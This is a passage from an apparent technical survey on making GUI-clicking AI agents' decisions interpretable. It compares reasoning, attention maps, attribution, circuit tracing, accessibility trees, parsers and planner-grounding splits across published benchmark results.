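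Reasoning is more useful when the model has to work out which element the instruction refers to. When Wang and colleagues replaced the target's name with a relational description, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's accuracy fell by 63.3 percentage points without a chain of thought and by 48.7 points with one. However, GTA1-7B did worse with reasoning on both kinds of instruction. Its developers had trained it to return only coordinates, and Wang and colleagues had to borrow a reasoning prompt from UI-TARS, so the result may reflect an unfamiliar format more than any general harm from reasoning.

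An early study of commercial models, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (Zhang, Gao and Xu, 2025), found similarly mixed results. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning. When the models had to draw a box around an element in ScreenSpot's phone screenshots, reasoning cut Gemini's accuracy from 50.2% to 21.5% and Claude's from 27.5% to 11.4%. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in working phone apps, reasoning raised Claude's success rate with Set-of-Mark from 55.2% to 64.7%, while Gemini's fell slightly. Reasoning may have helped Claude there because the marks meant it did not have to write coordinates.

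Zhang and colleagues also read Claude's reasoning for 67 AndroidControl cases that the model got right without reasoning but wrong with it. In six of them, the reasoning was correct but the final answer did not follow it. In 32, about half, the action marked wrong was a reasonable alternative that the benchmark did not accept. Gemini's interface did not provide the model's full reasoning, so researchers could not check it in the same way or use it to explain a click, even if it was faithful.

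Newer open models show the same pattern. Qu and colleagues switched thinking on and off in two versions of MiMo-VL-7B and two sizes of GUI-Owl. The models matched the reference action more often with thinking off in 21 of 24 comparisons. The largest gain, from 56.6% to 70.3%, was on a dataset of tasks that span several apps. All three exceptions were on the CAGUI dataset. Reasoning tended to help on steps where the direct answers were unstable and to hurt where they had been reliable. Models did better with reasoning when they had eight attempts and needed only one success.

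Some of this apparent harm could come from the scoring, because reasoning leads to more varied actions and the benchmarks accept only one. This can't explain the drop that Tang and colleagues measured, because each of their instructions had one correct target. The models that Qu and colleagues switched have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much stronger commercial agents of late 2026.

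### Longer reasoning or a short description of the target?

Asking an agent to write more is a poor way to make its clicks transparent. Extra reasoning slows the agent and often makes simple clicks less accurate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised Claude's average output on ScreenSpot from 37.6 to 238.5 tokens. That gives a reviewer about six times as much to read, and much of it may not have affected the click. Reasoning is easier to justify on steps that need planning, where it can improve the decision and gives the reviewer a plan to check.

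The part of the text that identifies the target is the most useful for diagnosing a click. Yang and colleagues use an output format that puts this description in its own field, separate from the long reasoning, and they used it to clean their training data. A larger model drew a box around the element in the screenshot that matched the description, and they kept the step only if the recorded click fell inside the box. A harness could run the same check on a live agent before carrying out each click. It would catch the "Notifications" error, where the text and the coordinates pointed to different places. It would miss the Italic button error from the toolbar example, because the description and the click would both point to the dividing line, and the larger model might misread it too.

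## Can attention maps and gradients show what drove the click?

A researcher who has the model's weights can examine the calculation that produced the click instead of relying on the agent's description of its target. Attention maps show which parts of the screenshot the model used information from. Gradients measure how much the model's output would change if part of the input changed slightly. If either method reliably identified the evidence behind a click, an agent would not need to list interface elements to be transparent.

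### The Pointing Game

In each layer of a vision-language model, every token takes in information from other tokens. Attention weights, which add up to one, determine how much the token takes from each. Each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of these weights in parallel. The weights from one word to all the image patches form a map that researchers can lay over the screenshot.

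Li, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs*, used such maps in a test called the Pointing Game. It has four steps:

1. Show the model a screenshot and ask where to click to carry out an instruction.
2. In one layer, take the attention from the last token of the instruction to each image patch, and average it over the heads.
3. Arrange the averages in the order of the patches and stretch the result to the size of the screenshot.
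4. Find the highest point and check whether it lies inside the target's box.

If the layer has H heads and A_h(i) is the attention that head h gives to patch i, the map's value at that patch is

map(i) = [A_1(i) + A_2(i) + … + A_H(i)] / H

Every layer produces its own map, so there are several ways to keep score. The results below are for ScreenSpot, which has 1,272 instructions:

| Model | Stated coordinates | Average over layers | One fixed layer | Any layer |
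|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.59% | 9.30% | 29.01% | 47.56% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.95% | 10.13% | 28.54% | 46.78% |
| SigLIP-400M | none | 1.58% | 2.12% | 24.92% |

Li, Shao and colleagues conclude that the Gemma models can often locate the target but struggle to express its position as coordinates.

The "any layer" column overstates this ability because it gives a model as many attempts as it has layers. If 30 layers each hit the target 2% of the time, independently, at least one would hit it on 1 − 0.98^30 = 45% of screens. The score of SigLIP, a model that matches images with text and cannot answer questions, rises from 2% to 25% when a hit by any layer counts. An agent could not click this way, because it would need to know where the target is to choose the successful layer.

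The fixed layer gives a fairer comparison, 29.01% against 9.59% for Gemma-3-12B. Li, Shao and colleagues chose the layer empirically for each model. If they used the benchmark's screens to choose it, the score is slightly too high, but with 1,272 instructions this could hardly explain the 19-point gap.

The gap is also evidence against using the map to explain the click. On at least 19% of the screens, attention peaked on the target but the model gave coordinates elsewhere, so the peak alone did not determine those coordinates.

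The maps are also coarse. Gemma-3-4B condenses each image into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 tokens, so on a 1920 by 1080 screen each token covers about 120 by 68 pixels. In the toolbar example, the token from x = 120 to x = 240 would cover much of "Save", the dividing line and most of "Save As". On ScreenSpot-Pro, which has tiny targets, the fixed layer scored only 0.44% for Gemma-3-12B and 0.32% for Gemma-3-4B.

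### Is the problem seeing or writing coordinates?

Li, Shao and colleagues tried to close the gap by drawing aids on the screenshot. One version adds an 8 by 8 pattern of dots labelled with their coordinates, and another adds a grid with a scale along each edge. A third, the Mark-Grid Scaffold, divides the screen into 64 numbered cells, and the model names the cells that contain the target's left, top, right and bottom edges. A program then enlarges that area and draws a new grid on it, and the model names the cells again. The click goes to the centre of the final cells, so the model never writes a coordinate.

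These are the results on ScreenSpot-v2:

| Model | No aid | Labelled dots | Grid with scales | Numbered cells and zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.72% | 18.75% | 21.88% | 95.20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.66% | 35.30% | 56.37% | 72.09% |
| GPT-4o | 20.83% | 24.61% | 47.56% | 62.97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.80% | 34.51% | 50.24% | 67.77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.94% | 15.64% | 25.79% | 33.41% |

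The jump for Gemini 3.1 Pro probably comes from a mismatch in coordinate scales rather than hidden spatial ability. The published prompts give (100, 100) as an example answer, and at least one also states the image's width and height, which implies that answers should be in pixels. But Gemini's computer-use positions run from 0 to 1000. A model that uses this scale for a button at (1440, 810) on a 1920 by 1080 screen will answer (750, 750), and a scorer expecting pixels will count a miss of almost 700 pixels. Sacco and colleagues found the same problem with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

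The results fit this account. Visible pixel scales barely helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, while replacing coordinates with cell numbers helped a great deal. A score of 11.72% is also hard to believe for a leading commercial model, since *GUI-AIMA* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025) lists 92.1% on the same benchmark for Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller general-purpose model. But the numbered cells come with a magnified second look, which could account for part of the gain. Li, Shao and colleagues do not report rescaling the original answers, which would take little work and would separate the two explanations.

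The answer format may also have lowered Gemma's stated scores and so widened the gap in the Pointing Game. But the format cannot be Gemma's only problem, because Gemma-3-12B still failed on two thirds of the screens when it had to give only cell numbers.

### When attention selects the click

Some agents avoid coordinates altogether and let attention choose the position. *GUI-Actor* (2025) describes a model that writes a special marker where the digits would normally go. A small added network compares the marker's internal vector, z, with a vector z_i for each image patch:

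score_i = (z · z_i) / √d

attention_i = exp(score_i) / Σ exp(score_j)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the sum runs over all patches. During training, every patch that overlaps the correct element's box counts as correct. If the box overlaps six patches, the ideal map gives each of them one sixth of the attention and every other patch none.

Zhou and colleagues use the model's existing attention heads. They append an extra token after the screenshot and the instruction, and combine its attention to the image patches across all heads and layers. To weight the heads, they find the word in the instruction whose internal vectors are most similar to those of the image, then favour heads in which that word attends strongly to the screenshot. The selected word is often not the most meaningful one, so it does not show which part of the instruction mattered. In a small training run, this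 weighting scored 42.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, only about two points more than weighting all heads equally. With full training, the three-billion-parameter model scored 53.8%, and 61.5% when it could zoom in and look again.

In both designs the map helps determine the click, which makes it better evidence than a map from the Pointing Game. It also shows the alternatives. If "Save As" had 45% of the attention and "Save" had 40%, a developer would know the choice was close, which a coordinate alone would not show.

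Even here, the agent may not click where attention is highest, because *GUI-Actor* adds a separate model that checks up to 20 candidate positions, starting with the one that has the most attention. The checker draws a red circle at each position and estimates whether the circle marks the right place. The agent clicks the first candidate whose score passes a threshold, so explaining the click requires the checker's scores as well as the attention map.

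A more basic limit is that the map shows which place the model selected but not why. If such an agent clicked the dividing line in the toolbar, the map would peak there whether the model had misread the line or misunderstood the relation. The vectors being compared already combine information from the instruction and other parts of the screen, so the reasoning that distinguishes the two errors happens before the map is computed.

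Training can make attention maps look cleaner than the decision behind them. In *V2P*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) inspected maps from *GUI-Actor*'s design and found attention spreading to the background and failing to distinguish an element's centre from its edges. They penalised attention outside the target's box and trained the rest to form a smooth peak at its centre. *V2P* scored 52.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 44.6% for *GUI-Actor* at the same model size. But this training also makes a tidy map weaker evidence about the model's reasoning. To find the button to the right of Save, a model has to use the Save button. Because the training penalises attention there, the map is less likely to show this.

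### Hiding parts of the screen

Researchers doubted explanation maps well before computer-use agents existed. By 2014, they were drawing gradient maps for image classifiers, marking the pixels to which the answer was most sensitive. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a model's learned weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same map. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights explain predictions poorly, since very different weights could often produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention could still provide one plausible explanation among several.

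Different methods produce different results for the same model. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to a fine-tuned image classifier and measured how often the region each method ranked most important lay on the labelled object. The rate was 24% for a method that masks random parts of the image, 34% for a gradient method, and 46% for a search for small sets of important regions.

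For a phone agent, AgentCPM-GUI, they used a version of this search called EAGLE. It divides the screenshot into regions and looks for a small set S that is enough to produce the agent's output and whose removal makes the output less likely:

score(S) = Σ P(token | only S visible) + Σ [1 − P(token | S hidden)]

Each sum runs over the tokens of the agent's written thought and its action. This is an attribution method, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Because it changes the input and reruns the model, it comes closer to a causal test than reading attention weights does.

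Chen, Sun and colleagues trained the agent in four ways on a set of 936 single-click Android tasks. They then measured how often the click was correct and how often EAGLE's top region fell on the target. They published percentages, all of which fit a test set of 65 tasks, and the counts below assume that size:

| Training | Correct clicks | Top region on target | Correct clicks with top region elsewhere |
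|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55 (84.6%) | 53 (81.5%) | 4 |
| Fine-tuning with some backgrounds masked or blurred | 56 (86.2%) | 55 (84.6%) | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards good clicks | 57 (87.7%) | 50 (76.9%) | 8 |
| Fine-tuning that penalises important regions off the target | 58 (89.2%) | 56 (86.2%) | 2 |

Rewarding good clicks made the agent more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the method's top region fell outside the target more often. In one example, two versions of the agent both clicked the correct checkmark, but the method highlighted different parts of the screen for each. In another, both versions returned a status message instead of clicking, and the method highlighted a "like" button for one and the intended "follow" button for the other. A developer could use such a map to form a hypothesis about a failure even when there is no click to examine.

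Chen, Sun and colleagues warn against reading the overlap as proof of what caused a click. They trained each version only once, and if there were 65 test tasks, the best and worst versions differ by three clicks. They also measured the phone agents only with EAGLE, the method whose scores they used to train the most accurate version. An agent can learn to do well on one measure of importance without changing as much on others.

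The score also gives every output token equal weight, so a long thought outweighs the few coordinate tokens. *GUI-Libra* addresses the same imbalance in training. The highlighted region may therefore explain the agent's written thought better than its click, and scoring only the coordinate tokens would be a more direct test. A highlighted region outside the target is not necessarily a wrong reason for the click, since a neighbouring label or heading can be legitimate evidence.

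### Tracing the calculation itself

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow a decision through a network's internal steps. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) present the first such method for models that take images, and apply it to Gemma-3-4B. For each of the model's 34 layers, they trained a transcoder, a substitute that approximates one part of the layer's calculation using a small number of active features at a time. People can interpret many of these features, such as one that responds to pictures of Mars. A program then estimates how strongly each feature contributed to later ones and to the answer, and human experts group the features into a readable diagram.

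The researchers tested a diagram by changing the features and watching the output. After the model identified a picture of Mars, they suppressed its Mars features and switched on those for Earth, and the later features and the answer changed to Earth. This is direct evidence that the features influenced the answer, which an attention map cannot provide. The method also suggested why the model miscounts a hand with six fingers: features for "hand" strongly activate "five" and overwhelm the features involved in counting. An agent might similarly click where a button usually sits rather than where it is.

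However, the method can't show why the model attended to a patch, which is important for explaining a click. It traces what information came from the patch but holds the attention weights fixed at the values they had for that input. It also takes a lot of computation. Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors. Calculating what activates the roughly 1,000 features in one diagram took another 20 processor-hours, before the experts began their work. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 32.5 steps per task for one Gemini model, and at that rate a diagram for every step would take 650 processor-hours per task.

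In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) used the same model to trace words in image captions back to patches. In their examples, removing the highest-ranked patches made the corresponding word less likely. When the question did not depend on the picture, such as "What is 20 + 30?", removing patches had almost no effect, as it should. They also tried to recognise false answers from the shape of the traced circuits, and achieved an AUC of 0.68 on 150 answers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer receives a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.68 is too low to rely on for approving clicks.

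A cheaper approach is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "left of Save" and "right of Save". The researcher then copies the internal values of one layer from the first run into the second. If the click moves towards the first answer, that layer carries information that affects the choice. Gradients can estimate the effect of many such swaps at once:

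estimated effect = (values in run 1 − values in run 2) · gradient in run 2

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested this shortcut on two models that control robots from camera images and instructions. The estimates closely matched the actual effects of patching in one model but not in the other. A gradient result about a clicking agent would therefore need checking with actual patching. Patching has limits too, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) cautions that researchers assemble circuit explanations from patching results and reuse them in ways that tests of a single site cannot generally justify.

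The closest work to a circuit trace of a computer-use agent is on an agent that reads text instead of screenshots. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a list of the actions available on live web pages, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. Many referred to plausible controls, such as a search box, that the page did not have.

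A simple classifier using the model's internal values could predict these errors before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80. Aghzal and colleagues also tried activation steering, which had made no clear difference in Jahin and Parvez's pointing test. In their own test, it corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. Steering lost much of its effect when they changed the list from JSON, a common data format, to numbered lines. The steering vector had apparently captured something about the format as well as the error.

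The researchers could not find a compact circuit behind the mistakes. Their best adjustment to specific components corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. The source of the decision also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element earlier and could still recover its name from its history after the researchers corrupted the list. A single diagram of how this agent chooses an element would therefore be wrong for many of its actions.

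As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a circuit trace of an agent that clicks from screenshots. Such a trace would have to cover the image, the instruction, the history and several coordinate tokens, and researchers would have to repeat much of the work for each model. They would also need the model's weights, which the developers of the leading commercial agents do not give to customers. Customers can still ask for a list of interface elements or supply one.

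## How can interface elements be made explicit, and what does each way cost?

A developer who can't examine a model's weights can still put a description of interface elements between the screenshot and the click. The software the agent is operating can supply a list of elements, a separate program can extract one from the screenshot, or the agent can write one itself. One model can also describe the target in words for a second model to find.

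In the toolbar example, "Save" runs from x = 100 to x = 160 and "Save As" from x = 170 to x = 250, with a thin dividing line in the gap. Suppose that both buttons run from y = 40 to y = 70, and that the user again asks for the button to the right of Save. A correct agent would answer like this:

| Method | The agent's answer | How the answer becomes a click |
|---|---|---|
| Tree from the software | e12 | The browser clicks the element with that reference |
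| Parser with numbered marks | 2 | The harness clicks the centre of box 2 |
| Planner and grounding model | "the Save As button, to the right of Save" | A second model converts the words to (210, 55) |
| Self-written list | a list of elements, then (210, 55) | The harness clicks the position |

### Elements from the software

Desktop and phone systems offer accessibility trees for their programs, much as browsers do for web pages. In Playwright's format, the toolbar would look roughly like this:

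```
- button "Save" [ref=e11]
- separator
- button "Save As" [ref=e12]
```

Clicking by reference removes three of the four errors that could explain the click at x = 165. The tree labels the dividing line as a separator, so the model should not mistake it for a capital I, and the model gives no coordinates, so it cannot misplace or wrongly scale them. It could still misunderstand "to the right of", but it would have to pick a listed element, and the reference would show which one.

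If the agent receives the tree without a screenshot, the tree is also a bottleneck. It contains everything the agent could learn about the current screen, so a developer can rule out any explanation that relies on something missing from it. But the tree doesn't explain why the model picked e12 or guarantee that the choice is valid. In a study by Aghzal and colleagues, nearly a third of the actions chosen by the text-reading agent were not on its list. A harness can at least catch such actions before carrying them out.

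This short format also leaves out positions. The model has to infer from the order of the lines that "Save As" is to the right of "Save", but a page's styling can display elements in a different order. Some trees include each element's bounding box, which solves the problem but makes the tree longer.

The main drawback is that many trees are incomplete. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of a million popular websites, which found accessibility errors on 95.9% of them, with an average of 56.8 per page. Some of these errors would not affect an agent, but missing image descriptions and form labels remove names it needs. *CUA-Suite* (2026) adds that DOM trees often miss widgets that a program draws itself. If the toolbar were such a widget, the tree might contain one unnamed drawing area and neither button.

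Trees can also be long. Gou and colleagues cite earlier work in which a page's full HTML took up to ten times as many tokens as its screenshot. Accessibility trees are more compact, but can be slow to obtain on desktops and phones. They can also be out of date if the screen changes before the agent acts.

### Boxes from a parser, with numbered marks

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, built a parser that needs only the screenshot. It works in five steps:

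1. A detection model draws boxes around buttons and icons. It learned to do this from 67,000 screenshots of web pages, with the correct boxes taken from the DOM.
2. Text-recognition software finds and reads any text.
3. A program merges the two sets of boxes, removing those that overlap by more than 90%.
4. Another model writes a short description of each icon.
5. The program draws the remaining boxes on the screenshot and numbers them, placing the numbers so that they overlap other boxes as little as possible.

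The agent's model, then OpenAI's GPT-4V, received the marked screenshot and the list of texts and descriptions. This is Set-of-Mark with marks from image analysis, whereas earlier web agents had mostly taken the boxes from the page's code.

For the toolbar, the list might contain "1: Save" and "2: Save As". If the text recognition misread the dividing line as a capital I, the list would have an extra entry, "I", and a developer could spot the mistake without rerunning anything. Other detection errors can still produce a correct click. Suppose the detector draws a single box around both buttons, from x = 100 to x = 250. Its centre is at x = 175, five pixels inside "Save As", so the agent would click the correct button even though the parser had not separated the two.

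The number ties the click to the record, because the harness looks up the box with that number and clicks it. How the model arrives at the number remains opaque. It may recognise the right element and still give the wrong number, especially on a crowded screen. Lu and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4V, in 112 short tasks, to give the number of a described element. Without the list of texts and descriptions, it was right 91.3% of the time on screens with fewer than ten boxes, but 62.0% on screens with more than forty. With the list, the figures were 100% and 90.0%.

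Gou and colleagues report a similar pattern on recorded web tasks. GPT-4 chose the correct element 42.3% of the time when given a written list of candidates and 25.6% when given a screenshot with marks, although only a sample of the tasks used marks. Marks can also cover what they are meant to identify. A number placed in the ten-pixel gap between the two buttons would hide the dividing line.

Parsing adds computation at every step. Microsoft's *OmniParser v2.0* page reports an average parsing time of 0.6 seconds per screenshot on an A100, a data-centre processor. That would add about 20 seconds to the average task of 32.5 steps that Aggarwal and colleagues measured.

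OmniParser greatly improved the accuracy of models that were poor at giving coordinates, raising GPT-4V from 16.2% to 73.0% on ScreenSpot. Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues report in *OmniParser V2* that the second version raised GPT-4o from 0.8% to 39.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Newer models, including Zhou and colleagues' small model, have since passed that score without a parser. With these models, the record a parser leaves of the elements on the screen is a better reason to use one than accuracy.

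### A planner and a grounding model

Gou and colleagues divided the agent's work between two models in a design called SeeAct-V. The planner, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, receives the task and the screenshot and describes the element to use. UGround, a grounding model with seven billion parameters, then receives the screenshot and the description and returns a position. It never receives the user's instruction. If each model sees only these inputs, the policy is

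P(click | instruction, screen) = Σ P(description | instruction, screen) × P(click | description, screen)

The sum runs over every description the planner might write. The last factor does not include the instruction because UGround, by design, does not receive it. The instruction can therefore influence the click only through the description.

For the toolbar, the planner might write "the Save As button, to the right of Save". If UGround returns (165, 55), the developer can see that the planner chose the right target and that the mistake came later. Running UGround again with only "the Save As button" would show whether mentioning Save had shifted the click to the left. The developer still can't see how the planner chose the target or how UGround matched the words to the image. The description also covers only one element, so it doesn't show which alternatives the planner noticed.

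Gou and colleagues manually sorted 60 failures from each part of three benchmarks, using the planner's description of the element. They counted a planning error when the description was wrong and a grounding error when the description was right but the position was wrong. Planning errors caused the most failures on every benchmark, usually because the planner had accurately described the wrong element. Grounding errors were frequent on ScreenSpot's phone and desktop images, where many icons have app-specific meanings, such as the stylised dollar sign of the payment app Zelle.

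*ClickAgent* (Hoscilowicz, Maj and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone agent with a similar division. One model decides on each step, a much smaller one called TinyClick finds the element, and the first model then judges whether the task is complete. The paper attributes 47% of failures to judging completion, 38% to deciding on the step and 15% to finding the element.

The agent depends on finding elements accurately more than the 15% figure suggests. When the researchers replaced TinyClick with an older model, success on everyday phone tasks fell from 72.5% to 47.6%. When the planning model had to find the elements itself, it completed no tasks. A developer can use the breakdown of failures to decide which part of this agent to improve next, but the proportions would change if any of its models were replaced.

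The record can also be worded to suit the grounding model. Hoscilowicz and colleagues told the planner to quote visible text where possible, for example by asking for the email with the subject "Meeting Agenda" rather than the first email. This raised success by about ten percentage points. A reader can check the new description more easily, but if the agent picked the email because it was first, the description no longer includes that reason.

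Using several model calls per step takes time. ClickAgent needed about 60 seconds per task, largely because the planning model had to write detailed descriptions of the screen. At first, the gain in accuracy made up for the delay. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 416 everyday desktop tasks. GPT-4o completed 1.9% of them alone and 11.5% with *GUI-Actor* as its grounding model, about the same as UI-TARS-72B, a single model trained for computer use. The leading commercial models now plan and give coordinates themselves, so separating planning from grounding no longer improves accuracy as much, though it still produces a description that the click depends on.

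### A list that the agent writes itself

In UI-in-the-Loop, the model writes the element list, its reasoning and the action in one response. For the toolbar, it might list "Save As" as a button with the box (170, 40, 250, 70) and end the response with a click at (210, 55). This needs no tree, parser or second model, and it works on any screen the model can read. The model can also include details that a tree might lack, such as whether a button is greyed out.

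But the harness clicks the model's final coordinate whether or not it falls inside a listed box. Recognition and choice both happen inside the same model, so both stay opaque. A developer could instead ask the model for the number of a list entry and have the harness click the centre of that entry's box. The list would then determine where the click lands, as it does with Set-of-Mark, but any error in the box would carry over to the click.

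Listing every element on the screen takes many tokens. If each of 60 elements takes 25 tokens, one screen takes 1,500 tokens, and a task of 32.5 steps takes almost 49,000. Listing only the relevant elements takes far fewer tokens but makes omissions ambiguous. If "Save As" is missing, the model may not have detected the button, or may have detected it and left it out as irrelevant.

### Targets that aren't on the screen yet

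An accurate list of visible elements can still lack the one the agent needs. In a narrow window, for example, the program might move "Save As" into a menu at the end of the toolbar. A DOM often includes content further down a page, but it can't include items the page hasn't loaded yet.

*Chart the Invisible* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 218 steps from 55 phone apps, asking them to reach a described element. The models chose the right action 90.1% of the time on the 26 steps where the element was visible, but 42.9% of the time on the 192 steps where it was hidden or partly cut off and they had to swipe. In 84% of the failures on the swipe steps, the model clicked a wrong element that was already visible. An element list could make this worse if the model treats it as the full set of options.

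Hu and colleagues trained a model called Hagasu on 540 phone screenshots to list every area that scrolls, where more content might be. A program drew these areas as numbered boxes on the screenshot, and a separate agent decided what to do. On 18 tasks that required swiping, average success for three agents rose from 64.8% to 82.7%, but the average run time rose from 91 seconds to about 140.

Hagasu found 78% of the scrollable areas on the test screens, and its lists were exactly right for only 43% of the screens. In one failed attempt in TrainPal, an app for train tickets, the agent kept swiping within a row of items that Hagasu had marked. Without Hagasu, the agent had scrolled the whole page and found the "View more" button.

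Better lists alone would not have solved the problem, because much of the difficulty lay in using the information. In a separate test on recorded steps, nine models recognised the need to swipe 46.0% of the time with no boxes, 53.9% with Hagasu's boxes and 52.6% with boxes drawn by people. Even when the boxes were correct, the models missed almost half of the steps that needed a swipe.

### Screenshots only, or both inputs?

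*OS-MAP* gives agents only screenshots. Chen and colleagues argue that screenshots are easy to capture, match what people see and preserve visual detail, while accessibility trees and Set-of-Mark images can be too long, leave out information, contain errors or be unavailable for visually complex programs. They concede that structured input sometimes leads to better results, but regard screenshots as the more general choice because newer methods increasingly rely on them. These are reasonable grounds for a benchmark that covers many programs, but the benchmark didn't test how much an accessibility tree would have helped.

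Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *DSAgentBench*, did run that comparison, on 275 data-science tasks in a working desktop environment. The tree gave each element's role, name, box and current state. These are the percentages of tasks that each model completed:

| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 23.6% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.3% | 24.5% |
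| GPT-5-mini | 15.2% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5% | 20.8% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 8.1% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 9.2% |
| o4-mini | 1.8% | 2.6% |

The average gain was 3.7 percentage points. Most models improved, but with only 275 tasks, some of the individual gains could be due to chance. Even with the tree, GPT-4o's failures came mainly from grounding errors.

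Each input can supply information the other lacks. The tree gives exact names and positions, and the screenshot shows unlabeled icons and anything the application draws itself. A program can also compare the two and warn of a mismatch, such as a button that appears in the tree but not in the screenshot.

However, giving an agent both the tree and the screenshot makes the record less conclusive. An agent that receives only the tree must have based its choice of element on the tree, the instruction and the history. An agent that receives both may have used the image and ignored the tree, and a developer can't tell from the log whether it did. Developers may therefore have to choose between a more accurate agent and a record that rules out more explanations.

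### Replacing the interface with structured state

Some researchers want agents to bypass buttons wherever they can. *StateAct* (2026) notes that different program states can produce the same screenshot, so its main agent reads and changes files and program data through code. It used a screenshot-and-click helper in only 28 of 108 tasks.

In *ASIL*, Xie and Chen (2026) make the broadest case for this approach. They wrote adapters for 15 programs, including LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the 3D program Blender. An adapter reads the program's files, runs scripts inside it or calls its programming interface, then describes its state as structured text in JSON. Each element has a stable identifier, a label, a value and a list of permitted actions. A spreadsheet cell might have the identifier "Sheet1!A1", and the agent can set its value directly. In the toolbar example, the agent could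 save the document under a new name without using the "Save As" button.

Xie and Chen compared this with ordinary clicking on 380 tasks, 80 of which involved more than one program. Both kinds of agent had the same tasks, starting files and scoring. The 60 easier tasks in the last column resemble those in OSWorld:

| Model | ASIL, up to 15 steps | Clicking, up to 50 steps | Clicking, easier tasks |
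|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.6% | 6.6% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 26.6% | 53.3% |

The ASIL agents averaged fewer than five actions per task. In one payroll task, GPT-5.4 used 15 keyboard actions trying to paste a table into a spreadsheet, while the ASIL version completed the task with one change to the file.

Structured state probably helps on these tasks, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Only the ASIL agents received text hints about what the scoring required. Removing the hints lowered GPT-5.4's score on 30 tasks from 29 to 26, so the hints explain only a small part of the gap. The clicking scores are also surprisingly low. Aggarwal and colleagues cite at least 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified for the slightly newer GPT-5.5, far above the 15.0% that GPT-5.4 scored on the tasks resembling OSWorld. The newer model and different tasks may account for part of this difference,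 but the clicking setup may also have held GPT-5.4 back.

ASIL also changes both what the agent receives and what it can do. Setting a cell's value in one action is easier than finding the cell, clicking it and typing, however the agent perceives the screen. So the comparison can't separate the benefit of reading structured elements from the benefit of more powerful actions.

ASIL had mixed results against other programming interfaces. On 60 LibreOffice tasks, it scored 28 to 38 percentage points higher than the program's own automation interface. On 20 tasks in the diagram editor draw.io, with GPT-5.4 it matched the existing agent interface, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it did worse.

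ASIL's adapters also can't handle closed software that has hard-to-read files and no scripting or programming interface. ASIL struggles when success depends on how something looks. On a harder set of tasks, GPT-5.4 fully completed none of the 24 photo-editing jobs in GIMP. Adding screenshots didn't help in a separate test on 44 GIMP tasks, where the average score was 44.1% without them and 43.7% with them. Xie and Chen suspect the agent lacked suitable editing actions.

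ASIL's logs are easier to read than a list of coordinates because they record which cell the agent changed and its new value. They would be just as readable if the agent had failed most of its tasks, so higher task success is not evidence of transparency.

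## What happened when agents were trained to name elements before acting?

Li and colleagues trained an agent, UI-in-the-Loop (UILoop), to list and describe interface elements before each action. It chose the right action on many more recorded phone steps than a similar agent that doesn't list elements. But much of that lead may come from its training data, and there is little evidence for the further claim that the lists make the agent more interpretable.

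### Do agents fail because they misread the screen?

Li and colleagues argue that a screen-to-action agent learns about elements only as a by-product of learning to act, so it often can't find the key element or tell what it does. They don't think reasoning text solves this, because the usual training and tests score only the final action. In their example, the task is to rename a document in an office app. The direct agent writes that it can't understand the elements on the screen and clicks the document's title. UILoop lists an icon at (84, 1061), describes it as a likely option to edit or save, and clicks it.

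Some outside evidence supports this diagnosis. *UIAnchor* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures of two small open agents, Qwen3-VL-4B and GUI-Owl-7B, and attributed 59.3% to errors with elements, clicks or actions, and the rest to planning, app errors, or running out of steps. All six of its percentages fit a sample of just 54 failures, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. The paper also warns that stronger agents may fail in other ways. Gou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 and GPT-4o for planning, found that planning errors were the most common. The objection therefore fits small models best, and UILoop is built on such models, the versions of Qwen2.5-VL with three and seven billion parameters.

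### A training set with the elements written in

Most earlier datasets pair an instruction and a screenshot with the correct action, and don't record which elements matter. Li and colleagues added this information in four steps:

1. They collected samples from six existing datasets and captured new screens from web pages, phone apps and operating systems.
2. The parser OmniParser V2 marked every element it could find.
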